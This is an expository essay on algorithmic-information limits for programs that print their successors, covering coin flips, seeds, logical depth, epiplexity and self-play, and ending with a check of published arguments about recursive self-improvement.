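A coin flip is an outside input with two possible values, so it adds at most one bit. If p flips n coins while it runs and then prints its successor q, the bound for outside input becomes

K(q) ≤ K(p) + n + constant

With 10,000 flips, K(q) is at most 1,000,000 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 1,011,000 bits.

p can get close to this limit by printing its own text followed by the flips. By counting short programs, we know that the chance that n random bits have a complexity of n − c or less is at most 2^−c. The same bound holds if the machine is also given a shortest program for p, because the flips happen after p is finished. Unless that unlikely event happens, K(q) is at least K(p) + n − c minus a constant, by the exact chain rule. For c = 20 and our constant of 1,000 bits, K(q) is at least 1,008,980 bits, except for a chance of less than one in a million. The successor's complexity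 therefore almost certainly exceeds p's by nearly 9,000 bits, compared with at most 1,000 bits for a closed program.

In a long line of successors the difference is much larger. A closed line gains at most 28 bits plus a constant in a million generations, but if each generation flips one coin and stores the result permanently, the millionth generation is almost certainly about twice as complex as p.

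The flips raise K(q) only if q keeps them and doesn't lose other information in exchange. Suppose p contains a block of 10,000 old coin flips and replaces it with 10,000 new ones to make q. Then K(q|p) is about 10,000 bits, because nobody can work out the new block from p, but K(q) is about the same as K(p).

The number of coin flips can also greatly overstate the information they add to the successor. Suppose p goes through the eight million bits of its own text, flips ten coins for each bit, and changes the bit if all ten show heads. This takes 80 million flips and changes about 7,800 bits. Gács shows that if a short program can compute the probabilities, the complexity of a random outcome is usually close to the logarithm of one over its probability. A typical set of changes has a probability of about 2^−89,000, so K(q|p) is about 89,000 bits.

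### The chance of printing a particular successor

Coins make it easy to print some complex successor, but they are a poor way to get a particular one. Let P(q) be the chance that p, with its coins, prints q. Levin's coding theorem gives the limit

P(q) ≤ C × 2^−K(q|p)

where C is a factor that doesn't depend on p or q.

If a sequence of n flips makes p print q, the sequence and a fixed routine describe q to a machine that has p. So n is at least K(q|p) minus a constant, and the chance of this sequence is 2^−n. But many sequences might lead to the same q, and their chances add up. The theorem shows that this hardly matters, because a q with many long descriptions must also have a short one. To prove it, we turn the chances into a code:

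1. Given p, a fixed routine runs p on every possible sequence of flips. Each sequence of n flips that leads to q contributes 2^−n to P(q).
2. The chances of all outputs add up to at most 1, so the routine can give each output its own piece of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its chance.
3. Every piece contains an interval at least a quarter as long that consists of all numbers whose binary digits begin in a certain way. Those first digits are the codeword for the output. The codeword for q has at most log₂(1/P(q)) + 2 bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another because the pieces don't overlap.
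4. A fixed decoder that has p can rebuild the pieces and turn the codeword back into q. So K(q|p) is at most log₂(1/P(q)) plus a constant, and rearranging this gives the limit on P(q).

If p runs forever on some sequences, the routine can compute only estimates that rise towards the exact chances. Gács solves this by giving q a new piece of length 2^−(k+1) each time the estimate for q passes another power of two, 2^−k. The pieces for q still have a total length less than P(q), and the codeword gets at most two bits longer.

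In *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, Vitányi (2012) wrote out a proof for the conditional case because he knew of no complete one in English. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sketches the same construction and notes that one decoder works for every condition, so C is the same for every p. If the procedure f that uses the flips isn't part of p, Vitányi's version multiplies the limit by at most 2^K(f), up to a constant factor.

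If K(q|p) is 100 bits, our usual constant of 1,000 bits makes C equal to 2^1,000 and the limit on q's probability 2^900, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For such a small K(q|p) we need a reference machine with a smaller constant, such as one that has the decoder built in and starts it when the first bit of a program is 1. On this machine K(q|p) is at most log₂(1/P(q)) + 5, so a q with K(q|p) = 100 has a probability of at most 2^−95, or about one in 4 × 10^28. For a q with K(q|p) = 10,000, even the larger constant gives a limit of 2^−9,000.

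Some programs come close to the limit. If p runs its flips as a program that can read p's text, it prints q with probability at least 2^−100, because the flips may form a shortest program for q. Copying the flips into the text can be far less likely to produce q. For example, if q is p followed by a million zeros, p needs a million tails in a row to produce q by copying, but might need only 80 specific flips if it runs them as a program and an 80-bit program can append the zeros.

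With N independent tries, the chance of printing q at least once is at most N times the chance with one try. A million tries raise the limit from 2.5 × 10^−29 to 2.5 × 10^−23. To make success likely, p needs about 2^95 tries, which would take more than a trillion years at a billion tries per second. Each additional bit of K(q|p) doubles this time.

The limit applies to one q named in advance. If 2^60 successors are acceptable, each with K(q|p) = 100, the chance of printing one of them could be as high as 2^−35, about one in 34 billion. At a billion tries per second, one could then appear within a minute. The difficulty of finding an acceptable successor by chance therefore depends on how many there are, which K(q|p) doesn't measure.

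### Seeds and physical randomness

Most programs that use random numbers don't flip coins. They use a pseudorandom generator, which computes a long sequence of numbers from a short starting value, the seed. If p contains the generator and reads a 64-bit seed from outside,

K(q) ≤ K(p) + 64 + constant

however many numbers p draws. A training program that draws 32 bits for each of a billion initial weights uses 32 billion pseudorandom bits, but they add at most 64 bits plus a constant. There are only 2^64 seeds, so p can print at most 2^64 different successors. If the programmer always uses the seed 0, p is a closed program and prints only one.

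John von Neumann wrote in 1951 that anyone who uses arithmetic to produce random digits is "in a state of sin", a remark that Finzi and colleagues quote. He was right if randomness is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The output of a good generator can pass every fast statistical test, but the generator and seed still limit its complexity.

If a line of programs takes one 64-bit seed at the start, a million generations add at most 64 + 28 bits plus a constant. The same number of generations can add 64 million bits if each one takes a new 64-bit seed from real coin flips and keeps it.

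Many processors contain a circuit that produces random bits from electrical noise. A program that copies a million of these bits into its successor adds about a million bits of algorithmic information, provided the noise is random. But operating systems often use these bits only to seed a pseudorandom generator. If a program copies a terabyte of output from a generator with a 256-bit physical seed into its successor, it adds at most 256 bits plus a constant.

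Randomness can also get into a training run through arithmetic. Computers round the results of sums, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and with some methods the order depends on which calculation finishes first. Two runs with the same code, data and seed can therefore differ in the last digits, and the differences can grow over many steps.

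Unpredictable rounding breaks the replay argument, which gave a bound of 101,001,284 bits for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters and a million training steps. Replaying the run would also require a record of the rounding. At one bit per parameter per step, that record would take 10^15 bits, more than 60,000 times the size of the weights file. The weights file then gives a better bound, 16 billion bits.

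K(weights) itself could be much higher than in a repeatable run. If rounding noise made the last two bits of every weight random, they alone would account for about two billion bits, perhaps without visibly changing what the network does. A programmer can remove this randomness and make the replay bound valid again by having the processor add in a fixed order, though this is usually slower.

### Random variants and a test

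Programs that search for improvements often make random changes and test the results. Suppose p generates random variants of itself until one passes a computable test D, then prints that variant as its successor.

If only one possible variant passes, the coin flips affect how long the search takes but not what it finds. A closed program could try the variants in order and find the same one, so the bound for stopping at the first success still holds. With a test of 5,000 bits, K(q) is at most 1,006,000 bits, even if p flips billions of coins.

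If many variants pass, the coin flips determine which one becomes the successor. Suppose p makes each variant with 100 flips and exactly one in 1,024 of the possible variants passes, which leaves 2^90. Given enough time, someone who has p and D can list all of these and specify the successor with 90 bits. Those bits are as random as coin flips, so there is only a tiny probability that they have a much shorter description. Together with p and D, they determine all 100 flips.

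Now let p repeat this for 1,000 rounds, each time starting from the last variant that passed. It flips about 100 million coins, nearly all of them for variants that fail. We can bound the result in two ways:

| What the description contains | Bits added to K(p) | Upper bound on K(q) |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 flips of each accepted variant | 100,000 | 1,101,000 |
| The test, and 90 bits for each accepted variant | 5,000 + 90,000 | 1,096,000 |

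The test has fixed ten bits in each round, or 10,000 bits in all, but describing them takes only the 5,000 bits of the test. After a million rounds it would have fixed ten million bits, and describing them would still take only 5,000. So a test can shape a very large part of a program without making that part very complex. By contrast, the 90 bits per round that make no difference to the test keep raising K if the successors retain them.

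Random bits may still be useful for encryption. The text of p would reveal the successor's encryption key if the key were pseudorandom, but not if it came from real coin flips.

Chaitin's limit on provable lower bounds implies that no computable test can confirm a complexity above a certain level. So p's coin flips can make the successor more complex with near certainty, but p can't select for complexity by measuring it.

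A test can greatly speed up the search for a particular q. Suppose q differs from p by ten changes, and each random try has a 1-in-1,024 chance of making a given change. The chance of making all ten at once is 2^−100. If the test recognizes each correct change separately, p can keep that change and move on to the next, so p needs only about 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 tries on average.

This is consistent with the coding theorem. Because p and D together determine q, K(D|p) must be at least K(q|p) minus a constant. A test that leads p to a particular complex successor must therefore contain the information about that successor that p lacks.

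### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin tried to prove mathematically that random mutation and selection can produce unlimited complexity. In an essay in Inference he calls his approach metabiology and describes it as "programming without a programmer". A single program takes a random walk, and the model accepts a mutation only if it makes the program fitter.

In the first version, a program's fitness is the integer it names. If mutations change individual bits at random, reaching the largest integer that any n-bit program can name takes time exponential in n. Chaitin calls this "evolution by exhaustive search".

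A later version is much faster because its mutations are programs. As Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe it, a mutation takes the current organism as input and prints a new one. The model draws mutations from the universal distribution by running coin flips as a program. Short mutations are therefore common, even if they change the whole organism.

The organisms in this version approximate Ω, the probability that a random program halts. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To do this, we run all programs in parallel until the ones that have halted account for at least the probability given by those n digits. Less than 2^−n of the halting probability then remains, so no other program of up to n bits can halt. Since this settles the halting problem for all these programs, the n digits have a complexity of at least n bits minus a constant.

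To see why the model is fast, let the organism be an estimate of Ω that starts at 0, and let the mutation Mₖ add 2^−k to it. The model accepts a mutation if the new estimate is still below Ω. After M₁, the estimate is at most 1/2 too low, because either the model added 1/2 or adding it would have brought the estimate to Ω or above. After M₂ the gap is at most 1/4, and after Mₙ it is at most 2^−n. These bounds hold as long as the model tries the mutations in order, since any others it accepts in between can only narrow the gap.

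The program for Mₖ consists of a fixed part and the number k. The number 1,000 takes 16 bits in the delta code, so if we ignore the fixed part, M₁₀₀₀ comes up about once in 65,536 tries. Adding the average waiting times from M₁ to M₁₀₀₀ gives about 43 million tries. A fixed part of ten bits would raise this to 44 billion, compared with roughly 10^301 for trying all strings of 1,000 bits. In general, the number of mutations grows like n²(log n)², according to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021).

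The difficulty is deciding whether an estimate is below Ω. If it is, we can confirm it by running programs until the total probability of those that have halted exceeds the estimate. If it isn't, we would wait forever. The model therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts.

The oracle also supplies the information. If we remove the coins and try M₁, M₂ and so on in order, the estimate after 1,000 answers from the oracle is just as good as in the random version, and describing it takes only those answers and a fixed routine. If we keep the coins and remove the oracle, the coding theorem limits the chance of guessing the first 1,000 digits to about 2^−1,000, times a constant factor. An outside judge who made the same choices as the oracle would add the same number of bits.

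Hernández-Orozco and colleagues acknowledge that the model may seem unnatural because it requires a solution to the halting problem. They defend it by comparing the biosphere to a huge parallel computer. They argue that we can't know whether a species will survive, but we find out when it dies out, just as we find out that a program halts when it does.

This comparison supports the idea of selection by trial, but it doesn't replace the oracle. Suppose we run programs for at most T steps and reject every estimate we can't confirm in that time. This test is computable, and describing it takes K(T) bits plus a constant. For T near 10^20, that is at most 79 bits plus the constant. The part of the estimate that the test fixes can't be more complex than this, however many mutations we try. With a longer time limit the estimate gets closer to Ω, but we can't use any computable schedule of time limits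 to determine how many of its digits are already correct.

The model's method for choosing mutations doesn't depend on the oracle. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) tested this method on synthetic and biological examples. Mutations drawn from an approximation of the universal distribution led to faster adaptation than uniformly random ones. We would expect this when the target has regularities that a short program can produce, as in the example with a million zeros.

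### Information about an outside target

Coin flips raise the complexity of a program without telling it anything about the world. We can make this precise using the mutual information between two strings x and y:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

This is the number of bits we save by describing x and y together. It is about zero for two independent series of coin flips, and about K(x) if y is a copy of x.

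Levin proved that neither computation nor randomness can be expected to increase this quantity by more than a constant. He compares trying to increase it to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. For the random case, Vereshchagin (2019) states in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* that if random processing of x raises its information about y by g bits, the average of 2^g is at most a constant 2^c. The chance that a positive quantity is at least 2^d times its average is at most 2^−d, so the chance of gaining c + d bits or more is also at most 2^−d.

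Let y be an answer key of 10,000 random bits made independently of p. If p flips 10,000 coins and stores the results in q, K(q) is almost certainly about 10,000 bits higher than K(p). But the chance that q has gained 30 bits of information about the key, beyond the constant, is less than one in a billion. About 5,000 of the flips will match the key, but someone without the key can't tell which ones.

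The bound on K counts every random bit in full, because K is the length of the shortest description of q. Levin's law concerns how much information q contains about something else, y, and random bits almost never contain any. If y is the successor q itself, the law gives nearly the same limit on the chance of printing q as the coding theorem, but it also covers partial success, such as learning 50 bits of a 10,000-bit key.

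A test that compares variants with the answer key can pass on information about the key, but it must contain the key or consult it. By the limit Gács proved for deterministic processing, a closed test with a complexity of 5,000 bits can contribute at most about 5,000 bits of information about the key, however many random variants it sorts through.

Levin also applied the law to mathematics. Gödel showed that no computable procedure can extend the usual axioms of arithmetic to a consistent theory that settles every question. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* quotes Levin's remark that the information missing from the axioms "plays the role of password", because no method of guessing can reveal a substantial part of it. A line of theorem provers that added axioms by flipping coins would become more complex with every flip, but would have zero chance of completing arithmetic without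 a contradiction.

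## What changes when computing time is limited

Kolmogorov complexity gives a program unlimited time to print its output, so the bounds so far are the same for a successor that took a second to write and one that took a year. The game-playing program AlphaZero shows what this leaves out. It learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. As Finzi and colleagues point out, the rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes and a short program can run the whole training process, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters and plays at a superhuman level.

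Suppose p is a self-play program of this kind in which only the number of games, N, still has to be filled in. It takes its random numbers from a generator with a fixed seed, so it is closed. After N games it prints a successor q that contains the trained network, with 20 million parameters of 16 bits each, or 320 million bits in all. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(N) + constant

For a million games the bound is 1,000,000 + 28 + 1,000 = 1,001,028 bits. For a single game it is 1,001,001 bits, because the number 1 takes one bit in the delta code. The bounds differ by only 27 bits, even though the first successor may be a champion and the second a beginner.

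The bounds are correct, because anyone who has p can get the champion by running the training. But AlphaZero's training took thousands of hours on specialized processors, so p is a poor substitute for q if you want to play chess today.

With unlimited time, we wouldn't need the network. A short program can play chess perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, but K doesn't measure running time.

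### Complexity with a time limit

The time-bounded complexity K^T(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within T steps. If we raise T, K^T(x) falls or stays the same, and for large enough T it equals K(x). We can compute K^T(x) by running every program up to a certain length for T steps, but there are usually too many programs for this to be practical.

Suppose p prints q in r steps. Since p is itself a program for q, K^r(q) is at most |p|. To get a bound from the time-bounded complexity of p, we use the same fixed procedure as before, which recovers p and then runs it. Let's assume that this procedure makes everything ten times slower. (On some machines the factor grows slowly with the running time.) If T steps are enough to recover p, then

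K^T′(q) ≤ K^T(p) + constant, where T′ = 10 × (T + r)

So the non-increase inequality still holds if the time allowed for q covers the whole run of p. For a line of successors, that time must cover the runs of all generations. Suppose a program of 1,000,000 bits prints p, now with the number of games filled in, within 10^9 steps, and p trains for 10^20 steps. Then the time allowed for q, T′, is slightly more than 10^21 steps, and the complexity of q within that time is at most 1,001,000 bits.

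Suppose we allow only 10^12 steps, which is enough to copy out a stored file of 320 million bits but not to repeat the training. The proof fails because the procedure doesn't finish in time. A program can still store the whole file, so the time-bounded complexity of q is at most about 320 million bits. It could be close to that, and so more than 300 times that of p, even though p received no input. We can't prove that its complexity is this high for a particular network, because there may be an unknown shortcut that computes the same weights quickly.

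We can prove a large increase for a different program, one that searches for the first million-bit string that no program shorter than a million bits can print within 10^20 steps. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits, so the string exists, and its time-bounded complexity for T = 10^20 is at least a million bits. But the search program consists only of a fixed routine and the numbers 1,000,000 and 10^20. If our 1,000-bit constant covers the routine, the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 1,000 + 28 + 79 = 1,107 bits.

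This search would take about 2^1,000,000 × 10^20 steps. A search that can run only a million times as long as the time limit can rule out only about a million programs, so the guaranteed complexity of its output falls to about 20 bits.

When a long computation is a search, a short hint can often replace it. Suppose the text of p contains an encrypted file, and p tries up to 2^60 keys until it finds the right one, then prints the decrypted file. Anyone with p and the 60-bit key can print that file almost immediately, so even under a short time limit, the output's complexity exceeds p's by at most 60 bits plus a constant. Nobody knows such a hint for AlphaZero's training, since each game depends on what the network learned from earlier games.

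### Levin's Kt

Instead of setting a time limit, Leonid Levin's measure Kt charges for time. Kt(x) is the smallest value of

length of the program + log₂(number of steps)

among all programs that print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs one bit. The encrypted file has the same exchange rate, because twice as many keys take twice as long to try and make the hint one bit longer.

In our example, a program of 1,001,000 bits prints q in about 10^21 steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is just under 70, so Kt(q) is at most 1,001,070 bits. Training a thousand times longer would raise this bound by only ten bits, so Kt hardly distinguishes the champion from the beginner either. Kt reflects the work of finding q by trying out programs, which takes roughly 2^Kt(q) steps, and the time needed to train one network is negligible by comparison.

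Time limits also break some rules that hold for K. For K, describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x, a property called symmetry of information. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) explains that this symmetry fails on average for Kt if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no fast procedure can reverse it. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one-way on ordinary computers.

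A time limit matters for injective functions. They can't lower K by much because we can recover the input by trying all possibilities, but we may not have time to do that. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) compares n random bits with a version of them scrambled by a reversible one-way function. Both versions contain the same n bits of information. Suppose we choose some of the original positions at random and ask whether the number of ones there is odd or even. Anyone with the original bits can count the ones, but no fast procedure that starts from the scrambled version does noticeably better than guessing. If p passed on its knowledge only in scrambled form, K would barely change, but the successor couldn't use that knowledge in a reasonable time.

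### Logical depth

Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string x at significance level c as the running time, in steps, of the fastest program that prints x and is less than c bits longer than the shortest program that prints x.

The margin c is necessary because the shortest program may be needlessly slow. A program that uses the simple series for pi is very slow, but a slightly longer one with a better series prints a million digits quickly, so these digits aren't deep. A million zeros aren't deep either. Nor are a million coin flips, because a program that stores them is fast and about as short as possible.

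The string we found by exhaustive search is deep. Any program that prints it within 10^20 steps has at least a million bits, which is at least 998,893 more than the shortest program, so its depth is more than 10^20 steps at every significance level up to 998,893. Bennett proposed a diagonal method for generating deep strings, which makes its output differ from the outputs of all fast, short programs. According to Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, he linked the existence of an efficient method to the open problem P ≠ PSPACE (roughly, whether some problems that need little memory still need a lot of time).

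By Bennett's slow-growth law, no fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one. Suppose a nearly shortest program prints p in s steps, p prints q in r steps, and q is about as complex as p. Adding a fixed procedure that runs p to the front of the program for p gives a program for q that is still nearly the shortest and takes about 10 × (s + r) steps. The depth of q therefore can't be much more than 10 × (s + r) steps, at a slightly higher significance level.

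If q is much simpler than p, this program may be far from the shortest one for q. Bennett's refined definition avoids the problem by measuring the time it takes to generate an object from an algorithmically random input. Bennett adds in his 1988 abstract, which Bédard reprints, that a process with random choices can't produce a deep object quickly either, except with small probability.

*Organized Complexity* (2016) notes that the depth of an evolving system can't increase suddenly. Storing coin flips, however, can raise K by a million bits almost instantly. Bennett applied the limit on depth to biology. Semenov and colleagues quote his view that the most probable explanation for organized information, such as the sequence of bases in DNA, is an extremely long evolutionary process.

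If a successor is much deeper than its closed predecessor, the predecessor must have run for a long time. A long run doesn't guarantee a deep successor, since p could count for a year and then print a million zeros. AlphaZero's network may be about as deep as its training was long, but proving this would require ruling out every program of nearly minimal length that produces the network much faster. Depth is also uncomputable, because its definition uses K. *Feasible Depth* therefore defines versions for machines with limited memory or time, and proves a slow-growth law for those too.

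A closed line that runs forever also has a limit on its depth. An infinite sequence is "strongly deep" if, for every computable time limit, the shortest program that prints its first n bits within the limit is longer than the shortest program that prints them with no limit, by a margin that grows without bound as n increases. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) cites Bennett's results that the sequence of answers to the halting problem is strongly deep and that no computable sequence is. The programs of an endless closed line, written down in order, form a computable sequence, so that sequence isn't strongly deep.

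### Structure and noise

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed two measures that show how much a successor could learn from data in a limited time, which none of the measures above do. One measures the structure it could learn, and the other measures what would still look random to it.

They start with a random variable X, such as a dataset drawn from some source. A model is a program P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and also generate samples. If the model gives x a probability P(x), encoding x takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits. We choose the model that minimizes

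length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of this model is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). The second term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

For a million coin flips, the best model gives every sequence the same probability, so the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. The model's program is tiny, so epiplexity is close to zero. For a long repetitive pattern, both quantities are small. Epiplexity is high only if a longer program predicts the data so much better that it saves more bits than its extra length adds.

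Finzi and colleagues also give a version of the non-increase inequality. If g is a reversible transformation, applying g increases S_T + H_T by at most the length of a program that undoes g, plus a constant, provided we add that program's running time to the limit. The bound depends on the reverse program because a model has to find the input that produced an output before it can assign the output a probability. With unlimited time, a program for g is enough. With limited time, undoing g may require a much longer program or be impossible, so even a short g can cause a large increase.

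The successor q of a closed program p is a single fixed string. One possible model prints q with certainty, so the epiplexity of q is at most its time-bounded complexity plus a constant. For an observer with enough time to run p, the epiplexity of q is at most |p| plus a constant, but it can exceed this bound for observers with less time.

### A large gain that is pure noise

A pseudorandom generator stretches k random bits into n bits that no fast test can tell from coin flips. Let ε be the largest advantage that any fast test has over guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that the generator raises the time-bounded entropy by more than

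n − k − nε − constant

Here the observer has polynomial time, so it can take at most a number of steps equal to a fixed power of the data's length. The theorem is about generators of increasing size, but take k = 256 and n = 1,000,000 as an illustration. If ε is one in a billion, the entropy rises by about 999,744 bits minus the constant. The ordinary Shannon entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits.

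The proof turns a fast model P of the generator's outputs into a series of tests, one for each j from 1 to n. Test j accepts a string if P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−j), which means P can encode it in about n − j bits or fewer. At most 2^(n−j) strings can pass, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A sequence of n coin flips therefore passes with probability at most 2^−j, and an output of the generator passes with probability at most 2^−j + ε. Adding these last bounds over all j shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average.

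The theorem assumes that such generators exist. They do if one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Time-bounded complexity, K^T, doesn't show this gain. For each seed, the generator with that seed built in is a short, fast program that prints the output, so the output's K^T is at most 256 bits plus a constant. An observer of random outputs, by contrast, doesn't know the seed and can't find it in time.

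But a model trained on the generator's output would learn essentially nothing, because Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. They also prove that, if one-way functions exist, some n-bit random variables have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. This lower bound grows very slowly, since log₂ n is about 20 for a million bits, and the proof doesn't give an example of such a variable.

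### Three rules for a row of cells

The same researchers used elementary cellular automata to test whether a simple computation could produce learnable structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of 0s and 1s in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a next state to each, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

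They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the final row from the starting row. The rule takes eight bits and the number of steps takes ten in the delta code, so all the final rows together have a complexity of at most 18 bits plus a constant, given the starting rows. But the networks didn't get the rule or the rows in between. The researchers used requential coding to estimate both measures for a dataset with 100 million tokens of final rows.

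| Rule | What the models learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Nearly perfect predictions, very quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Almost nothing, even with more training | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Partly successful predictions that kept improving | Medium | High |

The three programs are equally long and do the same amount of work, but only rule 54 produced much structure for the networks to learn. So a program's length and running time don't determine how much a limited observer can learn from its output.

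More computing power can also make epiplexity fall. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others worked out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, direct prediction was better, and its epiplexity rose as the models presumably learned how moving patterns travel and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, working step by step was better, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models had learned the short rule itself. Similarly, a chess program with limited time needs a large network, but with enough time it needs only the rules and an exhaustive search. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can also collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

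### More structure than the generating program contains

If a short program generates random data, we might expect an observer with more time than the program to need a model only slightly longer than the program. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that this is false. They consider a bound of the form

S_T₂(G(U)) ≤ length of G + constant

where G is a generator that runs for at most T₁ steps on random bits U, and T₂ exceeds T₁ by more than some constant. They think it likely that no choice of constants makes this true for every G.

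The reason is that generating data can be easier than predicting it. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. In one experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the model. The model's remaining uncertainty fell to exactly the number of hidden bits, as if it had tried every possibility for those cells and eliminated the ones that didn't fit. The training needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and epiplexity rose too, although hiding a cell barely changes the generating program.

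A second experiment used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol's probability depends on the symbol before it. The model received only part of the table of probabilities. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, whereas the generating program only had to look up probabilities. These experiments make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it.

The conjecture is consistent with the bound for a fixed successor q. An observer with enough time can reproduce q by running p, but to assign probabilities to the random outputs of G, the observer has to consider which hidden choices could have led to each output.

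### Does more structure help with new tasks?

Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, and that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular new task. In their chess experiment, they trained some models on games with the moves listed before the final position, and others on games with the final position first. Putting the final position first gave higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the models trained with the position first were better at judging which side was ahead, but about as good as the others at chess puzzles.

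The link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks was "largely untested", according to *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same researchers. Su and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tests, which is weak evidence with only five data points (p = 0.05). They then chose training data to increase epiplexity as fast as possible. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy, compared with 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with the best earlier method. For smaller models, the advantage over the earlier method was only 0.1 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

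Results for self-play have been mixed. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models invent programming tasks and learn by solving them. The estimated epiplexity of the tasks fluctuated wildly instead of rising steadily. The models got worse at solving tasks, and the tasks became repetitive. They argue that a loop without outside information is fundamentally limited, but warn that epiplexity "isn't yet widely validated".

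Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started with two untrained networks. One wrote short programs for a universal machine, and the other learned to predict their output. The researchers rewarded the first network for programs whose output pushed the second network further in the direction it had recently been learning. Rewarding output that was hard to predict would have failed, because the first network could have earned the reward by adding random bytes.

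As the researchers used more computing power, the second network got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and melodies, although it had never trained on natural data. Progress was much slower with programs drawn from a fixed distribution. The researchers used natural data to choose settings such as the learning rate, but picking one of 10,000 combinations, for example, adds at most 14 bits. If the random numbers came from a seeded generator, the trained network's K is barely higher than that of the training code. K therefore doesn't measure what the network gained from the computation.

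The data-processing inequality limits information about a particular outside source. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues from this inequality that synthetic data can help only if outside signals enter the process, which seems to contradict the result above. But Cowsik and colleagues suggest that their network learned general patterns, such as copying and recursion, that occur in many kinds of data. A network can learn from self-play that melodies often repeat, because computer programs also produce repetition, but it can't learn who composed them.

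## Checking published arguments about self-improvement

Since at least 2008, people have disagreed about whether these limits on complexity also limit software that improves itself. We can check their arguments against an inequality that combines the terms from earlier sections. Let pₜ be generation t of a line that starts with p₀, reads the input y and flips n coins. Then

K(pₜ) ≤ K(p₀) + K(y|p₀) + K(t) + n + constant

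This limits only the length of a description. An argument about self-improvement also needs a premise that connects this length with what a program can do. For each argument we can ask:

1. Which measure of complexity does it use?
2. What object does it measure: a program's text, its behaviour, a population or a whole history?
3. What can the system read after it starts?
4. How many generations does the argument cover?
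5. Does the system use random bits, and do its successors keep them?
6. Why would a more capable program have to be more complex?

### One sentence about Turing machines

On 15 June 2008 Mahoney listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement, in which agents repeatedly make themselves more intelligent. One argument against it was that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.

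Mahoney probably means K of the machine's text. His definition of self-improvement rules out outside information and selection by an outside test, so the input term is zero. But the definition still allows agents that flip coins and choose their own tests, and his claim leaves out any coin flips that the successors keep. It also leaves out the constant and the generation number.

A closed line's complexity barely rises in any realistic number of generations, which is a slightly weaker claim but a true one. To conclude that intelligence is limited, Mahoney would also need the premise that a more intelligent machine must be more complex, which his post doesn't state.

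One published argument in favour of self-improvement uses an estimate that the human brain can learn 10^9 bits of knowledge, although the genome contains only 10^7 bits. By these figures, the ability to learn takes at most a hundredth as many bits as the knowledge, so nearly all of the knowledge has to come from outside.

Mahoney also asked for a simple model in which agents improve without an outside test. The sequence of theorem provers built with Gödel's theorem is such a model if we measure improvement by what each machine can prove. By September he had written a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial" in an email that *A model of RSI* quotes.

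*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) repeats the claim about Turing machines and describes a formal model by Mahoney. In this model, a goal assigns a score to every output. Roughly, one program improves on another if it gets ahead in score and the other never overtakes it again. A recursively self-improving program prints a better successor, which prints a better one, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows at most like log n, the generation term missing from his earlier claim.

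Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is correct if knowledge means information about the outside world, because a closed line can gain at most K(t) bits of that information, plus a constant. But the scores in Mahoney's model can rise without limit. Let program number n print n × t when its input is t, and let the score be the number it prints. The millionth program then scores a million times as high as the first on every positive input, although specifying its number takes only 28 bits.

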